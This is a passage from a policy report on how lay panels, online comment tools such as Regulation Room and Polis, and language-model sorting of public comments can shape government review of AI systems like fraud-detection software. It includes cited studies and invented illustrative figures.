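| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors thought an accurate diagnosis mattered most to a stroke patient, while an offender or a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better. They also suspected that hiring and criminal justice data were more likely to be biased. The regulator used the findings in its guidance, where it tells organizations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions.

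However, a jury of 18 can give an unstable answer. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three hiring systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle option.

Belgium held a larger panel in 2024, during its rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), 16,200 people received invitations. Half of the invitations went to people in less favorable social and economic circumstances, because they are less likely to volunteer. A matched draw then picked 60 of the 1,170 people who signed up. Still, 47% of the members had some higher education, compared with a target of 41%.

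The members met over three weekends, and each received €320, or about €53 a day. The organizers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what European institutions and companies should focus on for the next five years. The panel produced nine "key messages", including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that people should stay involved in its decisions. Almost all the members approved each message.

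The Swiss panel met in November 2025 with a similarly broad task. Its 40 members picked five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent body to audit whether AI users follow ethical rules.

None of these panels judged a system that a government was about to buy. Amsterdam's Participation Council, the welfare recipients and advocates who objected to Smart Check, did assess a real model, but it was a standing body. Other panels on technology have the same gap. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes panels to decide how organizations may use people's data and cites assemblies with Anthropic and OpenAI on what the public wants from AI. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes an assembly in Brussels this autumn, where about 65 residents are to advise the regional government on sustainable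 digital technology.

### What residents can judge

Residents will not become statisticians or security engineers in four or five days. The Belgian organizers deliberately left out how AI works because they considered the members' expertise social rather than technological. One member abstained from a vote because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. Another said the panel naturally had little to say about the economy, since members knew less about it.

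In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) think this lack of preparation harmed the discussion. They attended every session of the Belgian panel and of a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds. The Belgian organizers provided no briefing at the start, so members lacked a common understanding of AI in the early discussions. In the last working session of the Commission's panel, a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

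The Belgian organizers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. But the questions were about attitudes rather than facts, so the results can't show whether members had learned more about AI or had been impressed by the 15 demonstrations they saw on the first day. The Swiss members also came away with a more favorable view of AI, and a vendor would welcome such a shift whether or not the members had learned anything.

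The UK juries are better evidence that lay people can do this work, because the organizers gave them a narrow choice between values and had experts explain each scenario. The OECD also recommends panels for dilemmas about values and problems with trade-offs. Professionals can't simply stand in for the public on such questions. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although they were not asked to give up any accuracy for it.

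But the UK jurors never had to ask whether the accuracy figures were true, because the organizers had chosen them to make the options clear, not to match the performance of real systems. In a review of a vendor's product, whether the vendor's figures are true would be one of the most important questions, and a lay panel can't answer it. Questions about the fraud software should be divided between residents and specialists.

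| Question about the fraud software | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| How many false accusations are acceptable for each real fraud it catches? | Lay panel |
| Is the vendor right that it falsely accuses only 1% of claimants? | Independent statisticians with access to the data |
| How long may an accused person have to wait for a caseworker to check? | Lay panel |
| Are the wage records it relies on accurate and up to date? | Data specialists and caseworkers |
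| Should the state also use it for disability benefits? | Lay panel |
| Could someone break in and change the scores? | Security specialists |

The technical work has to come first. A panel might accept the 1,000 false accusations implied by a 1% rate but reject 3,000, so its verdict would be worth little if the vendor's figure were wrong. A panel could also hear from caseworkers and claimants as witnesses, because they know things that neither the panel nor the statisticians do, such as which employers report wages late.

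Lay members can spot technical problems too. One UK juror pointed out that the data for the kidney system would favor people who were already healthier. Individual commenters with technical knowledge do the same in open dockets, but a panel can't be relied on to include someone who will.

### How organized interests can steer a panel

A panel's answer may depend heavily on how the question is worded. The UK juries had to choose between accuracy and explanation, but van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones. In those cases there is no trade-off. If a vendor persuaded an agency to put that choice to a panel, members might accept secrecy to get accuracy when a simpler product would have given them both accuracy and an explanation.

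A question can also be worded as if the main decision had already been made. The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart say this kept members from asking whether to develop them at all, and they make the same criticism of the Belgian questions. In the fraud case, a state that asks "What safeguards should this software have?" is treating the decision to buy it as already made.

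Organized interests can also influence a panel through its witnesses. Petit and Oleart found that the more than 40 experts involved in the Belgian panel came mostly from universities, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital-rights groups. The organizers' reading list included books by Microsoft's president and by the head of its AI division. A Microsoft representative sat on the seven-member committee that oversaw the process, and two other Microsoft employees were among the experts consulted or invited to speak. Before the last weekend, the organizers changed their choice of speakers to "re-balance" what they saw as too much criticism of AI among panel members.

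Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels were "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used them to make existing policy look like the public's choice. Their evidence does not fully support this. They say the Belgian members' economic proposals were mostly about attracting investment and keeping taxes low, but in its text the panel called monopolies in AI unsustainable and suggested a "robot tax" to pay for training. According to an announcement on the Brussels Press Club site, EU policy did not sufficiently reflect the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment. Petit and Oleart have stronger evidence that the organizers limited the discussion, since they both attended throughout, though they could follow only the French-speaking small groups. Nothing they report shows that Microsoft asked for any of these choices.

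Even a careful process can give panel members a partial view. The UK organizers had three people without a stake in the result check all the materials for bias. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Van der Veer and colleagues warn that this difference may have affected the votes. A panel on fraud software that heard from caseworkers but not from anyone falsely accused would have the same problem.

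The sponsor usually chooses the topic, as Belgium's foreign ministry did when it picked AI. The sponsor may also have a stake in the outcome. The EPFL AI Center hosted the Swiss panel and helped pay for it, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. The members then proposed long-term public funding for AI research and listed EPFL first among possible recipients. They may well have wanted this anyway, since 57% of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members also gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people who have heard mainly one set of experts may not know what was left out.

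The firms that run panels have interests too. A company that hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass the agency that hired it. Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, found that private companies specializing in public participation ran 37% of panels. Petit and Oleart report that Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the Belgian and virtual-worlds panels, lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.

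Campaigners may also get onto the panel itself. In South Australia, many people believed that members of interest groups had infiltrated a 2016 jury on storing nuclear waste. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* (Ryan, Parry and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government did not dare intervene for fear of appearing to tamper with the jury, and felt forced to accept its advice to drop the project. Matt Ryan, who wrote that account, had been deputy chief of staff to a premier of the state, so he may sympathize with the government. Still, the case suggests that a lottery does not rule out capture by a determined group. The Belgian panel excluded party employees, diplomats and its own organizers, but its published rules did not mention employees of AI companies or advocacy groups.

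### Verdicts and costs

If officials can ignore a panel's verdict, an organized interest that loses before the panel can still win by lobbying them afterward. *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, a practitioner's summary of OECD data, reports that public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in about two out of three cases. But officials may not carry out the recommendations they accept, and they can accept half while rejecting any that would end a vendor's contract. The figure probably also reflects the choice of topics, because officials are more likely to hold a panel when they are open to its advice.

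Some panels lead to major decisions. Ireland's voters repealed the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended repeal. The AI panels put officials under less obligation. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the Belgian members wrote a vision of what is desirable in AI rather than recommendations, so officials had nothing specific to accept or refuse. The Swiss proposals were specific, but no government had asked for them.

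In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel studies a ballot measure, hears from experts and from advocates on both sides, and writes a statement addressed to voters instead of officials. A city could similarly publish a panel's statement on a policing tool before the council votes. The council could still approve the tool, as Oakland's did against its commission's advice, but it would have to do so in public.

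Česnulaitytė reports that, for panels held up to 2019, a citizens' jury cost an average of about €66,600, an Oregon-style review €89,250 and a full citizens' assembly €1.8 million. The average jury had 34 members and met for four days, so it cost about €490 per member per day. Prices have risen since, but a jury would still have added only a few percent to the cost of Oakland's $2.25 million contract with Flock.

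The cost would be harder to justify if every system had its own jury. A jury for each of the 445 high-impact systems in the US federal inventory would cost about €30 million at those prices and require some 15,000 people to serve for four days each. It would also mean holding three times as many panels as the OECD recorded in all its member countries from 2021 to 2023. A cheaper option is to have one panel set standards for a whole class of systems, such as a limit on false accusations by fraud detectors, and have specialists test each product against them. The UK juries worked somewhat like this, since two panels informed guidance for many organizations. But a vendor would have much more reason to influence a panel whose verdict covered its whole market than one that considered a single contract.

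## Tests of changes that make open comment broader and easier to sort

Lay panels can cover only a few systems, while an open docket is cheap to run and lets anyone with relevant knowledge comment. Reformers have therefore also tried to improve open comment. Some of their changes bring in people or expertise that dockets usually miss, and others help officials process the comments.

### Outreach and human moderators

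In 2009, researchers at Cornell University opened a website called Regulation Room for proposals from the US Department of Transportation. They thought people stayed out of rulemaking because they didn't hear about proposals, couldn't get through the documents, mistook commenting for voting, or lacked the motivation. Park, Cardie and colleagues (2012), in *Facilitative Moderation for Online Participation in eRulemaking*, describe four proposals that went through the site. It worked like this:

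1. The department chose a live proposal.
2. The Cornell team looked for affected groups and contacted them through social media, email, phone calls and the press.
3. The team split the proposal into short posts on single issues, with simpler explanations than the official documents.
4. Law students moderated the discussion. They corrected mistakes, asked people for facts and pointed them to others with similar ideas.
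5. The team summarized the discussion and filed the summary as a formal comment.

| Proposed rule | Visitors | People who commented | Comments | Moderators' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on texting by commercial drivers | 3,665 | 18 | 32 | 16 |
| Airline passenger rights | 19,320 | 348 | 931 | 197 |
| Electronic recorders of truckers' driving hours | 5,328 | 68 | 235 | 104 |
| Accessible airline websites and kiosks | 12,631 | 31 | 103 | 60 |

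Only about 1 visitor in 90 commented, but most of those who signed up were new to federal rulemaking. Farina, Newhart and colleagues (2011) report in *Rulemaking 2.0* that 94% of registrants for the airline rule and 98% for the texting rule had never taken part in a federal rulemaking or weren't sure whether they had.

The texting rule shows how much turnout depends on news coverage. The team expected a flood of comments because the rule would affect millions of licensed drivers. But in January 2010 the department announced that it had already banned texting by these drivers, though it had only reinterpreted an old rule. The actual proposal came out two months later and got about a third as much coverage. The airline rule got much more attention. More than 600 news outlets and blogs carried the announcement, and one article in the *Washington Post* travel section helped bring in about 1,000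 visits in three days.

The site also had a participation bias. Among the people who stated their interest in the airline rule, 91% were air travelers and about 1% worked for a US airline. Groups representing pilots, flight attendants and airport workers either didn't answer the team or said they had decided not to comment. This bias matters less than it would in an ordinary docket, because the airlines could file their own comments.

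The evidence on quality is mixed. The site's advice on how to comment got only 0.37% of page views during the airline rule, and one visitor wrote to the team, "I can't figure out how to vote." Moderators seem to have helped more than written advice. Park and colleagues report that users often added details when a moderator asked for them, but their study had no comparison group without moderators.

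The department discussed comments from the site in almost 20 sections of its final airline rule and said they had influenced its decision to require clearer fare advertising, which airlines had opposed. An agency can cite comments to support something it already wanted, but the department's statement is still better evidence of influence than a bare mention. The final texting rule mentioned the site only twice, according to Nextgov's *Texting About A Texting Ban* (2010), and one of those mentions rejected a suggestion from the site that phones automatically turn off texting when a vehicle reaches five miles per hour.

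Many of the site's users commented once and never came back. *One and Done* (2016) used paid online workers to test ways to get such people to contribute more. Rewording the prompts did not change how much the workers wrote, and asking them to reflect on their own experience made their comments less relevant. They wrote less on pages that already had many comments, but more if others were posting during their visit. Paid workers have less at stake than someone accused of fraud, so the result on personal experience may not apply to claimants.

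Judge-Lord objects in *Public Pressure* to raising the "quality" of citizens' comments, since that means making them resemble the technical comments of lawyers and lobbyists. He is right that most individuals' comments belong to organized campaigns and are best judged as part of them. But a moderator can make a claimant's comment more useful without making it technical. Asking "What date did you report those wages?" would turn a complaint about fraud software into evidence that the state could check.

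Regulation Room changed who took part, and on fare advertising it probably affected whose input counted. It added work, because people had to do the outreach and moderation.

### Contact before a proposal exists

The most discussed topic on Regulation Room was peanuts on flights, for which the department had not drafted a rule. Late in the airline notice, it asked whether it should restrict peanuts to protect passengers with severe allergies, and invited personal stories. That question drew 454 of the 931 comments, nearly five times as many as any other topic. People with allergies may have cared more than other travelers, but they could also answer the question from their own experience, without first reading a draft rule.

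The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, has recommended more engagement of this kind. Its 2021 recommendation on early input about regulatory alternatives appears in Justia's *Administrative Conference of the United States July 2021* (2021). An agency can publish a request for information, hold listening sessions, or call the people a decision would affect.

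Early contact can easily make the imbalance worse, though, because organized interests are already involved at that stage, as industry was on the air-toxics rules. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, note that other research has also found extensive influence by organized commenters before the formal stage. According to Rossi and Stack (2023), many rulemakings have no participation from citizens or public interest groups.

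An early request can also lead nowhere, as it did for the thousands of people who wrote about copyright before the AI Action Plan.

Early contact therefore changes who takes part only if the agency seeks out people it doesn't usually hear from. In the fraud-software example, the state could ask legal-aid offices which mistakes their clients run into most often before it writes the tender. It could then require every bidder to explain how its product avoids those mistakes.

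### Paying groups to take part

California has paid outsiders to take part in utility cases since the 1980s. Its Public Utilities Commission, which sets electricity and gas rates, can order a utility to pay a customer group's fees for lawyers and experts, and the utility recovers the money through its rates. The group must show that taking part without the money would cause it significant financial hardship. It must also have made a "substantial contribution", which means the commission adopted at least part of one of its arguments or recommendations.

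Funding comments through a charge on the contract addresses the problem Olson described, because nobody has to collect 40 cents from each of 100,000 claimants to pay for a $40,000 comment. A 2% charge on a contract the size of Oakland's $2.25 million deal with Flock would raise $45,000, enough for one such comment.

The contribution requirement gives groups a reason to send useful arguments instead of long ones, but it also means they get paid only after the decision, and sometimes not at all. A legal-aid office that expected an even chance of payment would have to find $40,000 first and risk losing it. Long waits make this worse, and California's state auditor found in 2013 that the commission often missed its deadline for deciding claims.

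The program has mostly supported a small set of professional consumer groups, such as The Utility Reform Network, that appear regularly before the commission. These groups are organized interests too, though they speak for people who would otherwise have no representation. Utility cases also resemble trials, with witnesses and cross-examination, so a paid expert may accomplish more there than in a comment docket.

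For government AI, the difficulty would be choosing who decides on payment. An agency that decided on payment for reviews of its own fraud software would be judging whether its critics had contributed anything, and it might reward the mildest of them. An auditor or a separate board would be a safer choice. Funding would then change who takes part and probably whose input counts, since the new participants could afford the kind of evidence that regulators use.

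### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is a free online tool that replaces long comments with short statements. Anyone can add a statement, and everyone else can agree, disagree or pass. People can't reply to one another, which removes most of the reward for picking fights. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

To score a statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies those shares together. The estimate for one group is

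(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Suppose 900 claimants and 100 caseworkers vote on the fraud software, and the tool puts them in separate groups. (These numbers are invented.)

| Statement | Claimants who agree | Caseworkers who agree | Overall agreement | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop using the software" | 810 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 82% | 0.10 |
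| "A caseworker should check every match before a notice goes out" | 630 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple majority vote would rank the first statement higher, while Polis ranks the second higher. Polis's method makes a large mailing list less useful, because adding 9,000 more claimants would hardly change either statement's score.

Polis's scoring also gives any group the software recognizes something close to a veto. Suppose a vendor got 100 employees to vote alike and they formed a third group. If only 10 of them agreed with the caseworker check, the check's score would fall from 0.49 to about 0.05. Fake accounts could do the same, so Polis needs some control over who votes. Staff should also look at each group's scores, not only the final ranking.

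The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a process that Taiwanese volunteers and officials started in 2014 to discuss new laws, mainly on digital issues. In a 2015 discussion of Uber, participants split into camps for and against the company, but both camps wanted rules on matters such as insurance, and the government later adopted regulations along those lines. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2018 that vTaiwan had handled 26 issues and that about 80% had led to some government action.

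"Some government action" can mean many things, and officials helped choose issues on which they were ready to act, so the 80% probably overstates the tool's effect. Turnout could also be low. About 450 people, or roughly one resident in 50,000, took part in the discussion of online alcohol sales. The government also doesn't have to follow the results.

Polis mainly changes whose input counts, by favoring agreement across groups over the number of supporters. It makes taking part easier, but only for people who have heard of the consultation. It also collects less detail, so the state can't learn from votes on "the software is inaccurate" that one employer reports its wages a month late.

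### Expert volunteers for patent examiners

Peer-to-Patent, by contrast, asked outsiders for one specific kind of fact. A patent examiner must decide whether an invention is new, usually within a few days' work, and may miss "prior art", meaning earlier publications or products that show it isn't. In 2007, New York Law School and the US Patent and Trademark Office began a pilot in which companies could volunteer their applications for public review. Reviewers posted prior art, discussed it and rated it, and the site sent the ten best items to the examiner.

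The project had more than 2,000 registered reviewers, according to its first-year report. Examiners had by then issued 27 initial decisions on the applications, and in nine of them they used prior art from the site to reject a claim. They might have found some of that prior art without the site. The applications were also self-selected, since a company that expected trouble would have little reason to volunteer. Still, a third is a high success rate for public input. In 2011, Congress passed a law that lets anyone submit prior art on a pending application.

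The design works because an examiner can check a document without trusting the person who sent it. A competitor may send prior art purely to block a rival, but the examiner can still see whether the document describes the invention. Milgrom and Roberts's model relies on the same ability to check.

A state could ask a similarly narrow question about its fraud software, such as "Can you find an honest claim that it flags?" Outsiders would need a test version of the software, and the vendor would probably object that releasing one would help people cheat. The review would attract specialists and give more weight to people who find reproducible errors, since those are hard to dismiss. It would not help with questions such as how many errors are acceptable.

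### Removing duplicates

For dockets that attract campaigns, agencies use software to group identical or nearly identical comments. Reeve Bull, then ACUS's research director, explained on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151* that the program might find one set of letters 100% identical and another 95% identical. Staff can then deal with 100,000 copies fairly quickly. This is legal. An earlier ACUS recommendation, quoted in a blog post by the software company Texifter, says that agencies must consider all comments but don't need a person to read every copy.

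The risk is that a reviewer misses what a claimant adds to a form letter. Suppose 300 claimants use a legal-aid office's 285-word letter, and one of them adds 14 words: "My employer filed my wages under someone else's number, and the software never noticed." That letter is still 95% identical to the others, so a careless reviewer might never see the sentence that explains the error.

ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) suggests that when letters are nearly identical, agencies post only the text that differs. It also says they may post a single example of an identical letter, as long as their reported totals include the copies. Organizers could help by sending one comment with many signatures, though Regulations.gov no longer collects the number of people such a comment represents.

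Advocacy groups responded to a draft of the ACUS advice in Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*. They objected to treating real mass comments like fraudulent ones and said that participation matters especially for communities of color. The final version says that it is not meant to suggest mass comments are a problem, and it takes no position on whether agencies should consider the number of comments for and against a proposal.

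Done properly, removing duplicates changes only the workload. It does nothing for the typical docket with three comments.

### Checking who sent a comment

An agency can ask commenters to prove that they are human or to prove their identity. Regulations.gov checks that commenters are human with a test such as reCAPTCHA. ACUS recommends that agencies with their own comment sites consider doing the same, but it does not recommend requiring proof of identity.

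A human check stops simple bots, but it would not stop a contractor who pays people to paste in letters, and capable AI agents may get past it too. Proof of identity would have stopped most of the fake net neutrality comments, because the lead generators had people's names and addresses but not their passports.

A strict identity rule would also drive away real people. In the Center for Progressive Reform's study of five climate and energy rules, most individual commenters were anonymous. Some may only have skipped the name box, but others have good reasons to withhold their names. A claimant may fear that criticizing the fraud software will bring another investigation, and an immigrant may not want to give an address to a police department. Trade associations don't face these risks, so the rule would probably make participation bias worse.

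ACUS would deal with false names after comments are submitted. It recommends that people who find their names on comments they didn't write be able to ask the agency to remove the comment or the name, even after the deadline. If the agency relies on an argument in such a comment, it should keep an anonymous copy in the docket and say so in the final rule. This approach depends on people discovering the misuse, and few of them read dockets.

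An agency whose AI system is under review usually knows whom the system has affected, which gives it an option that ordinary rulemaking lacks. A state could mail a single-use code to each claimant its software had flagged, though nobody seems to have tried this. Claimants could then comment without being named publicly, and readers would still know the most important thing about each comment, that the software had flagged its writer. An outside body would have to hold the list linking codes to names, or claimants might not trust the process. The mailing would also tell claimants that the review exists.

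### Sorting comments with language models

Software that matches wording can't group letters that make the same point in different words. Language models can, so they could help sort AI-written letters that vary in wording. The CDO Council's *Comment Analysis* describes a federal pilot that had already built software to find themes and group comments with similar meanings.

A newer test used comments on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, ran 4,322 submissions through a series of programs:

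1. One program converts attached PDF files to text and drops pages that look garbled.
2. Another splits the files into paragraphs and scores each one, to remove headers and other clutter.
3. A language model reads each remaining paragraph, names the topics it raises and copies out a sentence or phrase for each.
4. The researchers merge topics that mean the same thing.
5. A public website shows every topic with its quotations, and links each quotation to the original comment.

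The model found 15,368 mentions of topics and supported them with 20,951 quotations. A check matched 99.1% of the quotations to the source text, and the model may have invented the other 190 or so. The researchers gave the model seven expected topics and let it add others. It found concerns that the EU had not listed, such as age checks and the power of payment companies to block sales.

The 99.1% figure shows that the quotations are real, but not that the model chose the right topics or noticed every point. Bertaglia and colleagues plan to test that later. About 135 submissions ended up with no topic. They may contain nothing of substance, but an agency would need to read them to be sure.

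The step that scores paragraphs is riskier than it looks. For each paragraph in an attached file, the program calculates

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the program normally passes the model only paragraphs that score at least 0.5. In an invented example, an ordinary paragraph might have values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0 and score 0.85, while a short table of false-accusation rates by race might have 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 and score 0.23. The program would skip the table, even though it could be the most important thing anyone submits in a review of fraud software. A fallback lets through some low-scoring paragraphs, mainly in short documents, and the program keeps a record of what it skipped.

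Scanning errors are worse because no later step can repair them. If a program reads across two columns instead of down each one, the model receives scrambled text.

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined whether the choice of model changes what officials see. They gave four language models 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods stores must stock if they accept food benefits. For each comment, the models had to say whether the writer supported the rule and what the main argument was.

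| | Models chose their own themes | Models chose from an expert list of 17 themes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on support or opposition | 93% to 96% | 91% to 93% |
| All four models agreed on the theme | 1.4% of comments | 29.9% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Accuracy on theme | Not measured | 41% to 70% |

A model that identifies support and opposition very well could still give officials a quite different picture of people's reasons than another model would. An agency that tested only for support and opposition would miss this difference.

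The disagreement is partly harmless. One convenience-store worker wrote that minimum display quantities would make perishable food spoil. The models' labels included "small store burden" and "inventory waste", and both are fair. But an official who reads only that 200 comments mentioned small-store burdens won't learn about the spoilage, and the spoilage suggests a specific fix, such as exempting perishable food from the minimum.

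The accuracy figures are uncertain because they rest on 150 comments that the researchers labeled themselves. Stronger models would probably score higher, but people disagree about such labels too. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators marked up answers from France's 2019 national debate and agreed only moderately on which passages were opinions, reasons or proposals.

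Lequeu and colleagues then used small models, which an agency could run on its own computers, to split 240,000 answers into single points and rewrite each point clearly. They argue that this treats citizens more equally, because people with less money or schooling tend to write less clearly. It could help claimants whose letters don't look like legal briefs, as long as the rewriting doesn't alter their facts and officials can see the original. The dataset leaves out answers longer than 600 characters, about 100 words. A claimant's one-page letter would have been too long for this dataset and too short for Tran and colleagues' study of AI consultations, which dropped anything under two pages.

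The most important error to avoid is losing a rare but decisive comment. Suppose a docket has 10,000 comments and the software has a 5% chance of missing the point made in any one of them. If 200 people make the same point, it will almost certainly survive. If only one engineer makes it, there is a 1 in 20 chance that no official will see it. Losing that one comment would lower the software's overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice.

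Random spot checks would rarely catch the loss either. If staff read 500 of the 10,000 comments, they would have a 5% chance of reading the engineer's. Running several models and reading the comments they label differently, as Najera and colleagues suggest, is a better use of staff time. Staff could also show all commenters how the software labeled their comments and let them object, since the engineer has the best reason to notice a mistake. The EU researchers' website already makes this possible for anyone who looks up their submission.

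An agency should also avoid using a vendor's model to sort comments about that vendor's products. Even if the model were unbiased, critics would have good reason to distrust the summary.

Officials may see this kind of sorting as a way to save time. It doesn't change who takes part, but it affects whose input counts, because officials will act on the comments and themes the software shows them.

### Publishing reasons and changes

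Better participation and sorting do little good if officials can ignore the result. Federal agencies must answer significant comments when they write rules, and a city could require itself to do the same when it reviews an AI system. After the review, the city would publish a table like this invented one for the fraud software.

| Point | Who raised it | Answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers often report wages late | 12 claimants and a legal-aid office | Accepted | The software waits 30 days before comparing wages |
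| Monthly accuracy tests cost too much | The vendor | Partly accepted | Tests every three months |
| The state should stop using the software | 400 form letters | Rejected, because caseworkers found fewer real frauds without it | Nothing |

The last column matters most, because Love's study showed that agencies often cite a comment without changing anything. Outsiders would also need the original plan to tell what had changed. They could compare versions of the General Services Administration's AI contract clause because the agency published its drafts.

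A duty to answer comments changes whose input counts, because a single good argument gets a reply no matter who sends it. It also makes the information capture that Wagner described more likely. Combining the duty with a page limit might help, but the limit would have to leave room for test results.

AI may make it harder to tell whether an agency's reasons are its own. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In 2021, ACUS advised agencies to disclose any computer-generated comments they rely on and to use reliable software to sort comments. That was before agencies could use today's language models to summarize comments or draft replies.

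ACUS has begun another study of the subject, covering how agencies use contractors and AI to receive, analyze and answer comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October 2026, ACUS asked the public for information by December 28, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). Marcum and Paine published a dashboard of comment counts partly to help people respond. The project's consultants will share at most $25,000, and the full conference won't consider their recommendations until December 2027 or June 2028.
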